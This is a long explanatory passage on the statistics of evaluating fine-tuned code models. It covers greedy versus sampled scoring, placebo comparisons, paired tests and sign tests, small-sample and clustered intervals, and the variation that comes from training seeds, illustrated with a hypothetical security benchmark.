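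A repeatable greedy score is much less useful as a measure of how often a model succeeds. It records only a pass or a fail for each task, so a task the model would solve 51% of the time can look the same as one it would solve 99% of the time. Averaging over tasks does not fix this. In the invented example, a benchmark made entirely of tasks like the one above would give the baseline a greedy score of 100% and a pass@1 of 50.1% under sampling.

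Users may also get different behaviour from what a greedy benchmark run measures. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's default temperature was 1. Temperature made little difference to the average share of tests passed on CodeContests, which was 15% at temperature 0 and 16% at temperature 1, but it mattered far more for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs where the budget allows, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

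Evaluators can sample answers and still repeat a run exactly. With a fixed sampling seed, Detent reproduced all 512 sampled answers in a test at temperature 1, even when the other requests in the batch changed. A team with such a system could publish ten sampling seeds and their scores. Anyone with the same installation could reproduce each score, and the spread among the scores would show the run-to-run variation.

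### A placebo comparison

A team that has only greedy scores can still estimate how far they move when quality stays the same by comparing the baseline with a trivially altered copy of itself. The copy serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. To make it, the team might convert the model from one 16-bit format to the other, or add random noise to its weights, far too little to affect its ability. The team then runs the copy on the same tasks and counts how many results switch, as it would for the fine-tuned model.

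Several copies give a better estimate of the typical difference than one. Suppose the hypothetical team makes five, and they produce 37, 43, 41, 38 and 44 insecure outputs against the baseline's 40. The typical difference (root mean square) is 2.8, so the fall from 40 to 32 after fine-tuning looks larger than a trivial change would cause. If the same copies pass between 79 and 84 functional tasks, the fall from 82 to 80 is within the range that trivial changes produce.

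The case for doing this with fine-tuned code models is inferred from the mechanism, though related fields use similar controls. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied the compression of a model that chooses between named options. They first ran the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and input orders to see how many decisions changed. They also cite Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the changes from compression that exceed those caused by restarts and batch changes.

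Researchers who study prompts use a harmless rewording as the control. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether a meaningful change to a prompt alters a model's answers more than a paraphrase does, and warns that comparing only with sampling noise would overcount real effects. In Chen and colleagues' audit of function calls, for example, repeating a prompt at temperature 0 hardly ever changed the result, but neutral edits, such as removing extra spaces or adding a label around the request, changed up to 4.4% of results between two wordings, as calculated from the paper's standard deviations. Average scores moved by at most 2 points.

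The alteration can be too small or too large. Khan and Tiwari's reruns in FP32 changed none of 2,294 decisions, so a placebo that small would make almost any gain look real. (Their model also answers in a single step, so an early difference cannot grow.) An alteration that is too large may make the model worse, and then it is no longer a placebo. A gain inside the range of the placebo results is poor evidence of a better model, but one outside that range could still be luck, because fine-tuning generally changes the weights more than a placebo would and so can change the outcome of more near-ties.

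## How much of a gain could come from the choice of tasks?

If the hypothetical team's security benchmark had contained a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the counts of 40 and 32 insecure outputs would probably have been different. *Task-sampling error* is the part of a gain's error that comes from the choice of tasks. Evaluators cannot detect it by running the same tasks again, but they can estimate it from how much the results vary between tasks.

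### Splitting the variance of a score

Miller calls the larger stock of similar tasks behind a benchmark a "super-population". The result on a task drawn at random from it varies for two reasons: tasks differ in difficulty, and a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, the two parts add up:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between attempts at the same task.

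Suppose each result is pass or fail, and a model solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*. Let *p* be the average of the *pᵢ* and *q* the average of their squares.

- The variance between attempts at task *i* is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which averages *p* − *q* over the tasks.
- The variance of the success probabilities between tasks is *q* − *p*².
- The sum is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

The usual formula for the standard error of a score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), uses this quantity, so it already covers both task-sampling error and the run-to-run variation of a single run.

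Averaging over *K* runs divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first part unchanged:

standard error = √((*V*_tasks + *V*_runs/*K*) / *N*).

In Miller's illustration, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V*_tasks 1/12 and *V*_runs 1/6. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The possible reduction was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the LeetCode problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Its average pass rate was 54%, so the total variance was about 0.25. Only about 0.07 of that came from differences between attempts, so repeated runs could remove little more than a quarter of the variance.

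Lowering the temperature does not avoid this limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions that a model answers correctly with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), every probability above a half becomes 1 and every other one becomes 0. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between tasks triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang found a similar shift in real comparisons on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short programs. Run-to-run variation was larger than task-sampling error at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. Greedy decoding can therefore replace error that averaging over repeated attempts would reduce with error that it would not.

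### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The simplest way to judge a gain is to combine the standard errors of the two scores:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

In the running example, insecure outputs fall from 40 in 100, with a standard error of 4.9 points, to 32 in 100, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The 8-point difference has a standard error of 6.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 5.

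That calculation is correct if the two models worked on different tasks. When they work on the same tasks, an unusually difficult set makes both of them look worse, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task first. Its variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two models' results rise and fall together from task to task. A positive covariance makes the paired standard error smaller than the unpaired one.

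Miller points out that only the success probabilities contribute to the covariance, because the luck in the two models' answers is independent. Pairing therefore removes error due to shared difficulty, but not run-to-run variation. If two models had the same probability of success on every task, the difference between their scores would have no task-sampling error.

For pass-or-fail results, the paired standard error depends on two counts. Suppose the changed model succeeds on *f* tasks where the baseline failed and fails on *b* tasks where the baseline succeeded. With *N* tasks in total,

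paired standard error = √( ((*f* + *b*)/*N* − ((*f* − *b*)/*N*)²) / *N* ).

### The same eight points, with different evidence

The hypothetical team reported only the two totals. Fine-tuning might have fixed 20 insecure outputs and broken 12 secure ones, or fixed 9 and broken 1. Either would reduce the number of insecure outputs from 40 to 32.

| | 20 fixed, 12 broken | 9 fixed, 1 broken |
|---|---|---|
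| Insecure before and after | 20 tasks | 31 tasks |
| Secure before and after | 48 tasks | 59 tasks |
| Covariance of the results | 0.072 | 0.182 |
| Paired standard error | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 95% interval for the change | 3 points more to 19 points fewer | 2 to 14 points fewer |
| Exact sign test | p ≈ 0.22 | p ≈ 0.02 |

The *sign test* in the last row uses only the discordant tasks, here the ones that fine-tuning fixed or broke. If the two models are equally good, each discordant task is like a fair coin toss. Thirty-two tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12 about 22% of the time, so the first result is unremarkable. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time.

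If fine-tuning reduced the number of failed tasks by eight overall, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if it broke no more than two tasks. The p-value is 0.04 with ten tasks fixed and two broken, and 0.06 with eleven fixed and three broken.

Readers who know only the totals cannot do this calculation. Scores of 40 and 32 are compatible with 8 to 72 discordant tasks, and so with a paired standard error of 2.7 to 8.4 points. If the team published its result on each task, readers could calculate the standard error.

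Wang compares the sign test with two other common methods, the paired standard error and the *bootstrap*. The bootstrap repeatedly draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, to make new sets of the original size, and records how much the difference varies between sets. When there are many discordant tasks and the gain is small compared with their number, all three methods amount to comparing *f* − *b* with √(*f* + *b*). The ratio (*f* − *b*)/√(*f* + *b*) is 1.4 for the 20-to-12 split and 2.5 for the 9-to-1 split.

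### How large the paired error usually is

Wang calculated paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For two models of similar ability with one answer per task, he found that the paired standard error is usually close to

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*),

which is also the standard error of one model's score. The rule lets a reader judge a published gain without the results on each task.

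He explains the pattern with a simple model in which both systems have the same success probability *pᵢ* on each task *i*, so their scores differ only because of run-to-run variation. The variance of the difference per task is then twice the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). He assumes that the *pᵢ* follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, which is U-shaped, so many tasks are nearly always or nearly never solved. Under that distribution the average is half of *p*(1 − *p*), and doubling it gives the rule.

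On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the rule gives a standard error of 2.2 points for models that solve half the tasks and 1.8 points for models that solve 80%. With a single run of each model, a gain would have to be about 4.4 points in the first case and 3.5 in the second to reach p < 0.05. For the hypothetical security test, the rule gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which corresponds to about 24 discordant tasks. If fine-tuning had fixed 16 of these and broken 8, the sign test would give p = 0.15, so on this estimate the team's 8-point fall is weak evidence.

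The rule does not hold for multiple-choice tests on which models are close to guessing. It also failed for two submissions to SWE-bench Verified by SWE-Fixer, a coding system. Wang attributes this failure to the use of a fixed filter instead of a fresh answer from the model. All his data come from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold as well for security checks.

Repeated runs can reduce the error much further. Wang gives these figures for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. "Averaged" means that each model has run enough times to make run-to-run variation negligible.

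| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging remove different errors, so using both reduces error more than using either alone. The task-sampling error that the two models do not share remains, because some tasks suit one model better than the other.

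Wang found that in paired comparisons this remaining error is usually smaller than the run-to-run variation. It was typically less than half as large on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about a sixth as large when he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. A fine-tuned model and its baseline are also closely related, so a team that compares them may gain a lot from averaging over several answers per task. With 36 answers per task, the total error in Wang's SWE-bench example would fall to about a quarter of the run-to-run variation in a single run.

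He tested this on the results from the same two training runs. An unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per task, and 3.5 when he averaged the results over five consecutive saved versions of each model.

If one model answers each question correctly with probability 60% and another with probability 61%, averaging over enough runs will show that the second is better, but the advantage may still be too small to matter.

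### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

Most of these intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation is too poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

They tested it by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generating 200 sets of results for each. With 100 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger for smaller benchmarks.

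The failure is easiest to see when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model writes no insecure programs on 50 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/50) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 50 tasks had proved the model never writes insecure programs. With one insecure program in 50, the interval would extend below 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate *r* for which the observed score *s* satisfies

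|*s* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*).

The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed score, so the standard error does not become zero when the score is zero. If none of 50 programs are insecure, the interval is 0% to 7.1%.

The other alternative is a *Bayesian interval*, which starts by treating all pass rates as equally plausible and then updates on the results. After *c* passes on *N* tasks, the pass rate has the distribution Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *N* − *c*), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For the same 50 tasks, it runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. Both methods take a line or two of code.

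Using a better method than the normal interval matters most for models that rarely write vulnerable code, and less for scores in the middle of the range. For the hypothetical team's 32 insecure outputs in 100, the normal interval is 22.9% to 41.1% and the Wilson interval is 23.7% to 41.7%.

A paired comparison can have few discordant tasks, meaning tasks that only one of the two models solves, even if the benchmark isn't small. Suppose fine-tuning fixes four of 100 tasks and breaks none. The normal approximation gives p = 0.04, which looks significant, but the exact sign test gives p = 0.125. With fewer than six discordant tasks, the sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

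Bowyer and colleagues propose using a Bayesian simulation to calculate paired intervals. It draws 10,000 random combinations of the two models' success rates and the correlation between their results, and gives more weight to combinations that fit the data better. Every non-Bayesian interval they tested on small paired samples contained the true difference too rarely. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 tasks, presumably because so few of the random combinations then fit the data. So it would be a doubtful choice even for HumanEval's 164 tasks.

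Researchers don't agree on how many tasks are needed for the normal approximation to be safe. Wang accepts it above about 100. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold, and both they and Arawjo advise against the bootstrap for small samples. The exact sign test works with any number of tasks if the discordant ones are independent, but it gives only a p-value, not an interval for the size of the gain.

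### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each task is an independent draw, but benchmark makers often collect tasks in groups, such as several bugs from one software project or several questions about one text. A model that does well on one task in a group is likely to do well on the others, so the benchmark contains less information than the same number of independent tasks would.

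Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error grew when he accounted for groups of related questions. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. A security benchmark that translates each task into several programming languages has the same structure as MGSM.

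His correction for a paired comparison adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/*N*) √( Σ_groups ( Σ_tasks (*dᵢ* − *d̄*) )² ).

Here *dᵢ* is the difference on task *i* and *d̄* is the average difference. If tasks in the same group tend to change together, their differences add up in the inner sum instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

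The more convincing version of the hypothetical result, with 9 tasks fixed and 1 broken, may not be statistically significant after this correction. Suppose the 100 tasks cover 20 types of vulnerability, with five tasks each, and fine-tuning fixed all five tasks of one type and four of another but broke one task of a third. The clustered standard error is then 6.2 points, twice the earlier figure, and the 8-point fall is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The sign test's p-value of 0.02 would also be invalid, because the test assumes that the ten tasks whose results changed are independent. The fine-tuned model may well have learned to avoid two types of vulnerability, but the result is little evidence that it would do better on other types.

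Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the groups in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 Python repositories (a repository is the store of a project's code). Across 129 public submissions, a median of 3.4% of the variance in results lay between repositories. This share is written *ρ*, and with *m* tasks from each source it multiplies the variance of a score by the *design effect*:

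1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Even a small *ρ* matters when *m* is large. Qiu compared 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark with 40 tasks drawn from only two repositories, 20 from each. The standard deviation of the score rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the concentrated sample was only about as precise as 26 random tasks. A laboratory that tests on part of a benchmark to save money should therefore spread its tasks over many repositories. Concentrating the sample had a far larger effect on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates rather than from 100 templates raised the standard deviation from 2.7 to 9.2 points.

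The same formula gives a rough estimate of how precisely the full SWE-bench Verified measures performance on other repositories. If the 12 repositories contributed equally, each would have about 42 tasks, and the standard error of a single model's score would be about 1.5 times the usual figure. Unequal contributions would increase it further. The factor may be smaller for a paired difference between two models, since both may do poorly on the same repositories.

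Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time when the 40 tasks came from eight repositories and 53% of the time when they came from two. With only one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was no variation between repositories to resample. When Qiu instead estimated *ρ* from ten earlier submissions and widened the ordinary interval to match, coverage rose to 94–95%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals based on the normal approximation were too narrow on small samples, and they got good results only with a Bayesian model of the groups.

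### Does the choice of tasks matter if everyone uses the same benchmark?

Some evaluators run a model several times on a benchmark and base their interval only on the spread of those runs. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, uses intervals of this kind. Wang calls them incorrect because people use such a benchmark to judge a general ability, and an interval that ignores the choice of tasks is too narrow for that purpose.

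The argument for basing intervals on runs alone is that the tasks never change. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. If a model always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks, its score never changes between runs, but the usual formula still gives an interval of about 10 points on either side, which is far too wide for a claim about only those 100 tasks. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to testing models that select papers for literature reviews, similarly calls sampling error "meaningless" when the model has classified every paper under study.

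Both positions are correct for the claims they concern, and the numerical difference can be large. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues about intervals that pool all the attempts from repeated runs of code tests, as if each attempt were a separate task. Such an interval is about twice too wide for the fixed set of problems and about twice too narrow for new ones. The earlier figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five runs on 100 problems, show how this happens:

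| Standard error of the average score | Points |
|---|---|
| For these 100 problems (run-to-run variation only) | about 1.2 |
| Treating the 500 attempts as 500 separate tasks | 2.2 |
| For new problems of the same kind | about 4.4 |

The pooled figure in the middle row is right for neither claim.

A common benchmark gives both models the same tasks, but one model may still be better suited to those tasks by luck. On a deterministic server, the 8-point fall would recur exactly even if fine-tuning had fixed 20 tasks and broken 12, but a developer writing other programs might still see no improvement. The team's claim of "safer code" is about those other programs, so its interval has to include task-sampling error.

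Once several models solve some of the tasks in a small benchmark, a lead of a few tasks can arise by luck, as on an easier test, even if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Another defence of small benchmarks is that every success on such hard tasks is informative. Wang accepts this for important open problems, where one success is enough.

The wider interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger super-population, which Miller describes as hypothetical. No benchmark maker draws tasks at random from all the programs people might want. An interval that includes task-sampling error therefore covers new tasks collected in the same way, but it is little guide to results on code in another language or for another kind of software.

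The dispute matters more as the number of answers sampled per task grows. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified comparison, the task-sampling error was about a sixth of the run-to-run variation. With one answer per task, including the task-sampling error would widen the interval by about 1%. With 36 answers per task, the two errors would be equal, and leaving out the task-sampling error would make the interval about 30% too narrow. Neither interval accounts for variation between training seeds, because both are calculated for two fixed trained models.

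## What can one training seed show about a training method?

The hypothetical team wants to recommend its training method to people who would train their own models with it. Those people need to know how much the result changes when training is repeated, but the team has only one fine-tuned model.

### A thousand programs from one model

Suppose the team samples ten programs for each of its 100 security tasks. The baseline writes 400 insecure programs out of 1,000, and the fine-tuned model writes 320. If every program counts as an independent observation, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, and p is about 0.0002.

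The team then repeats the fine-tuning with two new training seeds, and the new models write 390 and 360 insecure programs. The three gains are 8, 1 and 4 points, averaging 4.3. A test that treats the 3,000 programs from the fine-tuned models as independent gives p = 0.015, while a test that treats the three models as the observations gives p = 0.17. The second test is the right one for a claim about the method, because the team has trained only three models with it.

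Statisticians use the term *pseudo-replication* for this mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in tests of agents, where a paper runs four models on three tasks and reports a sample size of twelve. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts all the answers to a prompt and its paraphrases as one unit, and notes that counting them separately always overstates the amount of information.

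A larger benchmark does not help either. As Wang points out, a training seed can affect many tasks together, whereas the randomness in sampling affects each answer separately. If an unlucky seed makes a model less likely to check its input, the model will do worse on every task that needs that check, however many there are.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different reward rules, using three seeds for each, and measured how far each model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The effect was statistically significant in all six models, but for the rule that rewarded accuracy, the three effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A laboratory that ran only the second seed would have found a significant effect with the opposite sign from the other two.

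Research on secure code has the same weakness. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) trained one model on a full set of code and another on only its secure code, then gave each model five prompts, three times each. The three answers to each prompt were identical, so the repetition added no information, and there was still only one model per dataset. The paper calls its evidence that secure data led to more secure output "weak but supporting".

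### How far models from the same method differ

The problem was well known in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, before it became an issue for language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two influential studies. Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed, keeping an algorithm's settings fixed, and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a video game benchmark where researchers often compared averages of five runs. They found that a change with no effect would look beneficial in such a comparison about half the time, as expected if any higher average counts as an improvement. When they accounted for the uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.

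Agarwal and colleagues proposed dropping the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This makes comparisons steadier, but it can hide a method's occasional bad failures.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran finished models with 20 different sampling seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model, mainly on mathematics competitions with 30 or 40 problems. These figures do not measure how much retraining the models with a different seed would change the scores.

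In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times and found that the starting values of the new parameters and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation in results. The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tasks and reported variances that correspond to standard deviations from about 0.3 to 4.3 points.

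Several recent studies measured training-seed variation in code models:

- *To See is Not to Master* (2026) taught three models to use an unfamiliar programming library. It generated new training data for each of its four repetitions, so its figures include that source of variation too.
- Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used reinforcement learning to train models on short Python problems. Their score is mainly the average share of unit tests passed.
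- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, try to improve a small open model.
- Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 48 correct HumanEval solutions and tested it on 84 other HumanEval tasks. He compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with a new method called S₀ tuning, which trains only the starting state of the model's recurrent layers (the layers that carry a running memory of the text). LoRA's *rank* sets how many weights it adds.

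| Training | Seeds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *To See is Not to Master*, three models | 4 each | 0.3 to 1.5 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 4 | 1.3 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2.5 points |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, final models from Claude Code | 3 | 1.7 points |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, final models from Codex | 3 | 6.9 points |
| Young, S₀ tuning | 10 | 1.7 points |
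| Young, LoRA at rank 24 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| Young, LoRA at rank 48 | 10 | 17.0 points |
| Young, LoRA at rank 64 | 10 | 18.9 points |

These figures also include any run-to-run variation that the evaluations did not remove. Still, they range from a fraction of a point to nearly 19 points, so no single number would apply to all code models.

Two of the largest values come from failures in training. At rank 48, one of Young's ten models fell from 48.8% before fine-tuning to 4.8%, and that model accounts for about four fifths of the variance. The other nine gained about 7 points on average, so a laboratory that trained only one model would probably have reported an improvement and missed the collapse. At rank 64, eight of the ten models were worse than the baseline.

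Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a similar pattern outside code when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they describe spending several weeks building five new training sets because their accuracy scores did not improve. They then retrained one configuration with three different seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret.

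A trend seen with a single seed can disappear when more seeds are run. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) trained one model at each of four training-set sizes, all with seed 42, and the error fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the sets grew. With three new seeds per size, the average error at every size was between 3.97% and 4.07%.

### What three or five seeds can establish

With several trained models, the team can test the average gain against the spread between them. Suppose the baseline is a fixed model, the team fine-tunes it *n* times, and the gains have a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error of the average gain is *s*/√*n*. For a small *n*, the multiplier 1.96 is too low because *s* is itself a rough estimate, so the *t-test* uses a larger one. It is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five. The average gain reaches p < 0.05 when it exceeds

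*t* × *s* / √*n*.

If *s* is 4 points, the average gain must exceed 4.30 × 4/√3 = 9.9 points with three seeds, or 2.78 × 4/√5 = 5.0 points with five, to be significant at the 5% level. An average gain of 8 points is therefore significant with five seeds but not with three. For example, if three seeds give gains of 4, 8 and 12 points, p is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 18.

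The calculation assumes that the baseline's score is exact. If its count of 40 insecure programs was high by chance, the same error makes every fine-tuned model look better by comparison, and adding more training seeds will not reveal it.

A comparison of two training methods has two *arms*, or groups of trained models, and scores vary within each. The table assumes an observed standard deviation of 4 points in each arm. Its last column is about the *permutation test*, explained below.

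| Models per arm | Gain needed over a fixed baseline | Difference needed between two trained arms | Lowest possible p-value in a permutation test of the two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.9 points | 17.2 points | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9.9 points | 9.1 points | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6.4 points | 6.9 points | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 3.8 points | 0.00001 |

With three models per arm, the required difference is slightly smaller than for a fixed baseline, even though the second arm adds variation. The difference is smaller because the test uses all six models to estimate the spread, which it assumes is the same in both arms. That assumption can be badly wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used 15 seeds to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and found that one standard deviation was five times the other. Welch's version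 of the t-test does not assume equal spreads.

Every t-test also assumes that the averages follow roughly a bell curve. Three models are too few to check this, and an occasional collapse would violate it. The permutation test avoids this assumption. If the two methods are equivalent, the labels on the six models are arbitrary, and each of the C(6, 3) = 20 ways of dividing the models into two groups of three is equally likely. Only two of the 20 put the three highest scores in the same group, one in each direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. With four models per arm there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

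*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained three code models with a new method and three with a standard one. In one setting, the worst of the new models beat the best of the others by 4.4 points in pass@1. A two-sided permutation test gives p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three models per method. A t-test gives a value well below 0.05 because models trained with the same method scored almost the same. The difference is probably real, but this conclusion assumes that a fourth seed would not behave very differently.

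Some studies use the same seeds for both methods and compare the models in pairs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat the alternative in all three pairs on two code benchmarks, by averages of 1.5 and 1.4 points. A sign test on three pairs gives p = 0.25 even when all three agree, and a unanimous result needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Sharing a seed doesn't necessarily make a comparison more precise, either. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the two methods' results for the same seed had a correlation of −0.36, and pairing widened the interval.

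The same ratio of effect to standard error is much weaker evidence with three seeds than with many. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) found an overall effect 1.94 standard errors from zero, which gave p = 0.19 with three seeds but would give p = 0.05 with many.

Showing that one method is more *stable* than another takes even more seeds. If the scores of three models have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points. With ten models, it runs from about 3 to 7. *AQLoRA* (2026) compared two fine-tuning methods on three seeds each and found that the variance of one was 71 times that of the other (p = 0.03). The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds each and to 1.2 with six seeds each.

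In the same study, three training runs with one seed varied as much as runs with six different seeds. The software did not make the GPU calculations deterministic, so runs with the same seed still produced different results. For these tests, it doesn't matter whether the differences between the trained models came from the seed or from rounding.

Using more seeds is practical when the trained part of the model is small. *Peer Pressure* (2026), a study of training for code security, used three seeds for its training curves, eight or twelve for several other experiments, and 24 for one comparison.

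### When one seed has to do

A team with one trained model cannot estimate the spread, so it has to use a figure from other models, and whether a gain passes can depend on that figure. If the true standard deviation is known to be 4 points, a single gain over a fixed baseline needs to exceed 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points, and the hypothetical 8-point gain just passes. If it is 5 points, the threshold is 9.8 and the gain fails. If the 4 points are an estimate from ten other models, the multiplier rises to 2.26 and the threshold to 9.0, so the gain also fails.

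Borrowing a standard deviation from other models is most defensible when they share the base model, the training method, the amount of data and the benchmark. Even small differences can matter. In Young's experiment, increasing the rank from 24 to 64 raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 18.9 points. When he repeated the ten S₀ models for another comparison, their standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points. A change that large in either direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

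A team can also estimate noise from its own training run, without training more models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with different starting values and ten with different data orders, each with about a billion parameters. The variation from each source correlated closely with the variation among the last checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The researchers therefore use the final checkpoints to estimate noise.

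This is reasonable for comparing benchmarks but riskier for judging a fine-tuning method. A high correlation does not mean that the two spreads are equal, and the models were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed. If that seed produces a model that scores 8 points below models trained with other seeds, the last few checkpoints may all have similarly low scores.

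*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed when measurements within the run show that the variation between seeds must be small. Its example is the number of tokens a fast drafting model gets accepted at a time. The spread across prompts is good evidence about that one drafting model, but it doesn't directly show how much a retrained one would differ. The guide rules out single-seed claims about a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or about a method's stability.

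Relying on one training seed is safer when the effect is very large. In *To See is Not to Master*, fine-tuning raised one model's pass@1 from 23% to an average of 48%, and no standard deviation in the study exceeded 1.5 points. Any one of the four models would have supported the conclusion. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained each version of a tutoring model only once, and reports a failure in 100% of cases at every LoRA rank and on 200 new cases. The 200 cases alone would be evidence about only one model, but the models at different ranks were trained separately and had the same outcome.

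A single run shows little about a training method when the gain is of ordinary size. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) compared two ways of training a production coding model, running each once at two model sizes. The new method scored 3.0 points higher at both sizes on a 100-task benchmark. Even if the methods were equally good, the two results would agree in direction half the time by chance, and the paper says the difference could plausibly be noise from the seed or from sampling.

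### The dispute over seed spread as a yardstick

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that a change to the training data or settings should count as an improvement only if the gain is larger than a change of seed alone would produce. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. On HumanEval, the final models scored 11.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Averaged over all the checkpoints of the ten runs, the standard deviation was 1.11 points.

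They also note that this spread is usually well below the 95% interval for a single score, so developers can act on smaller gains. Part of the difference arises because the spread is a standard deviation rather than a 95% interval. The rest arises because all ten models were tested on the same tasks, so shared difficulty cancels out, as in a paired comparison.

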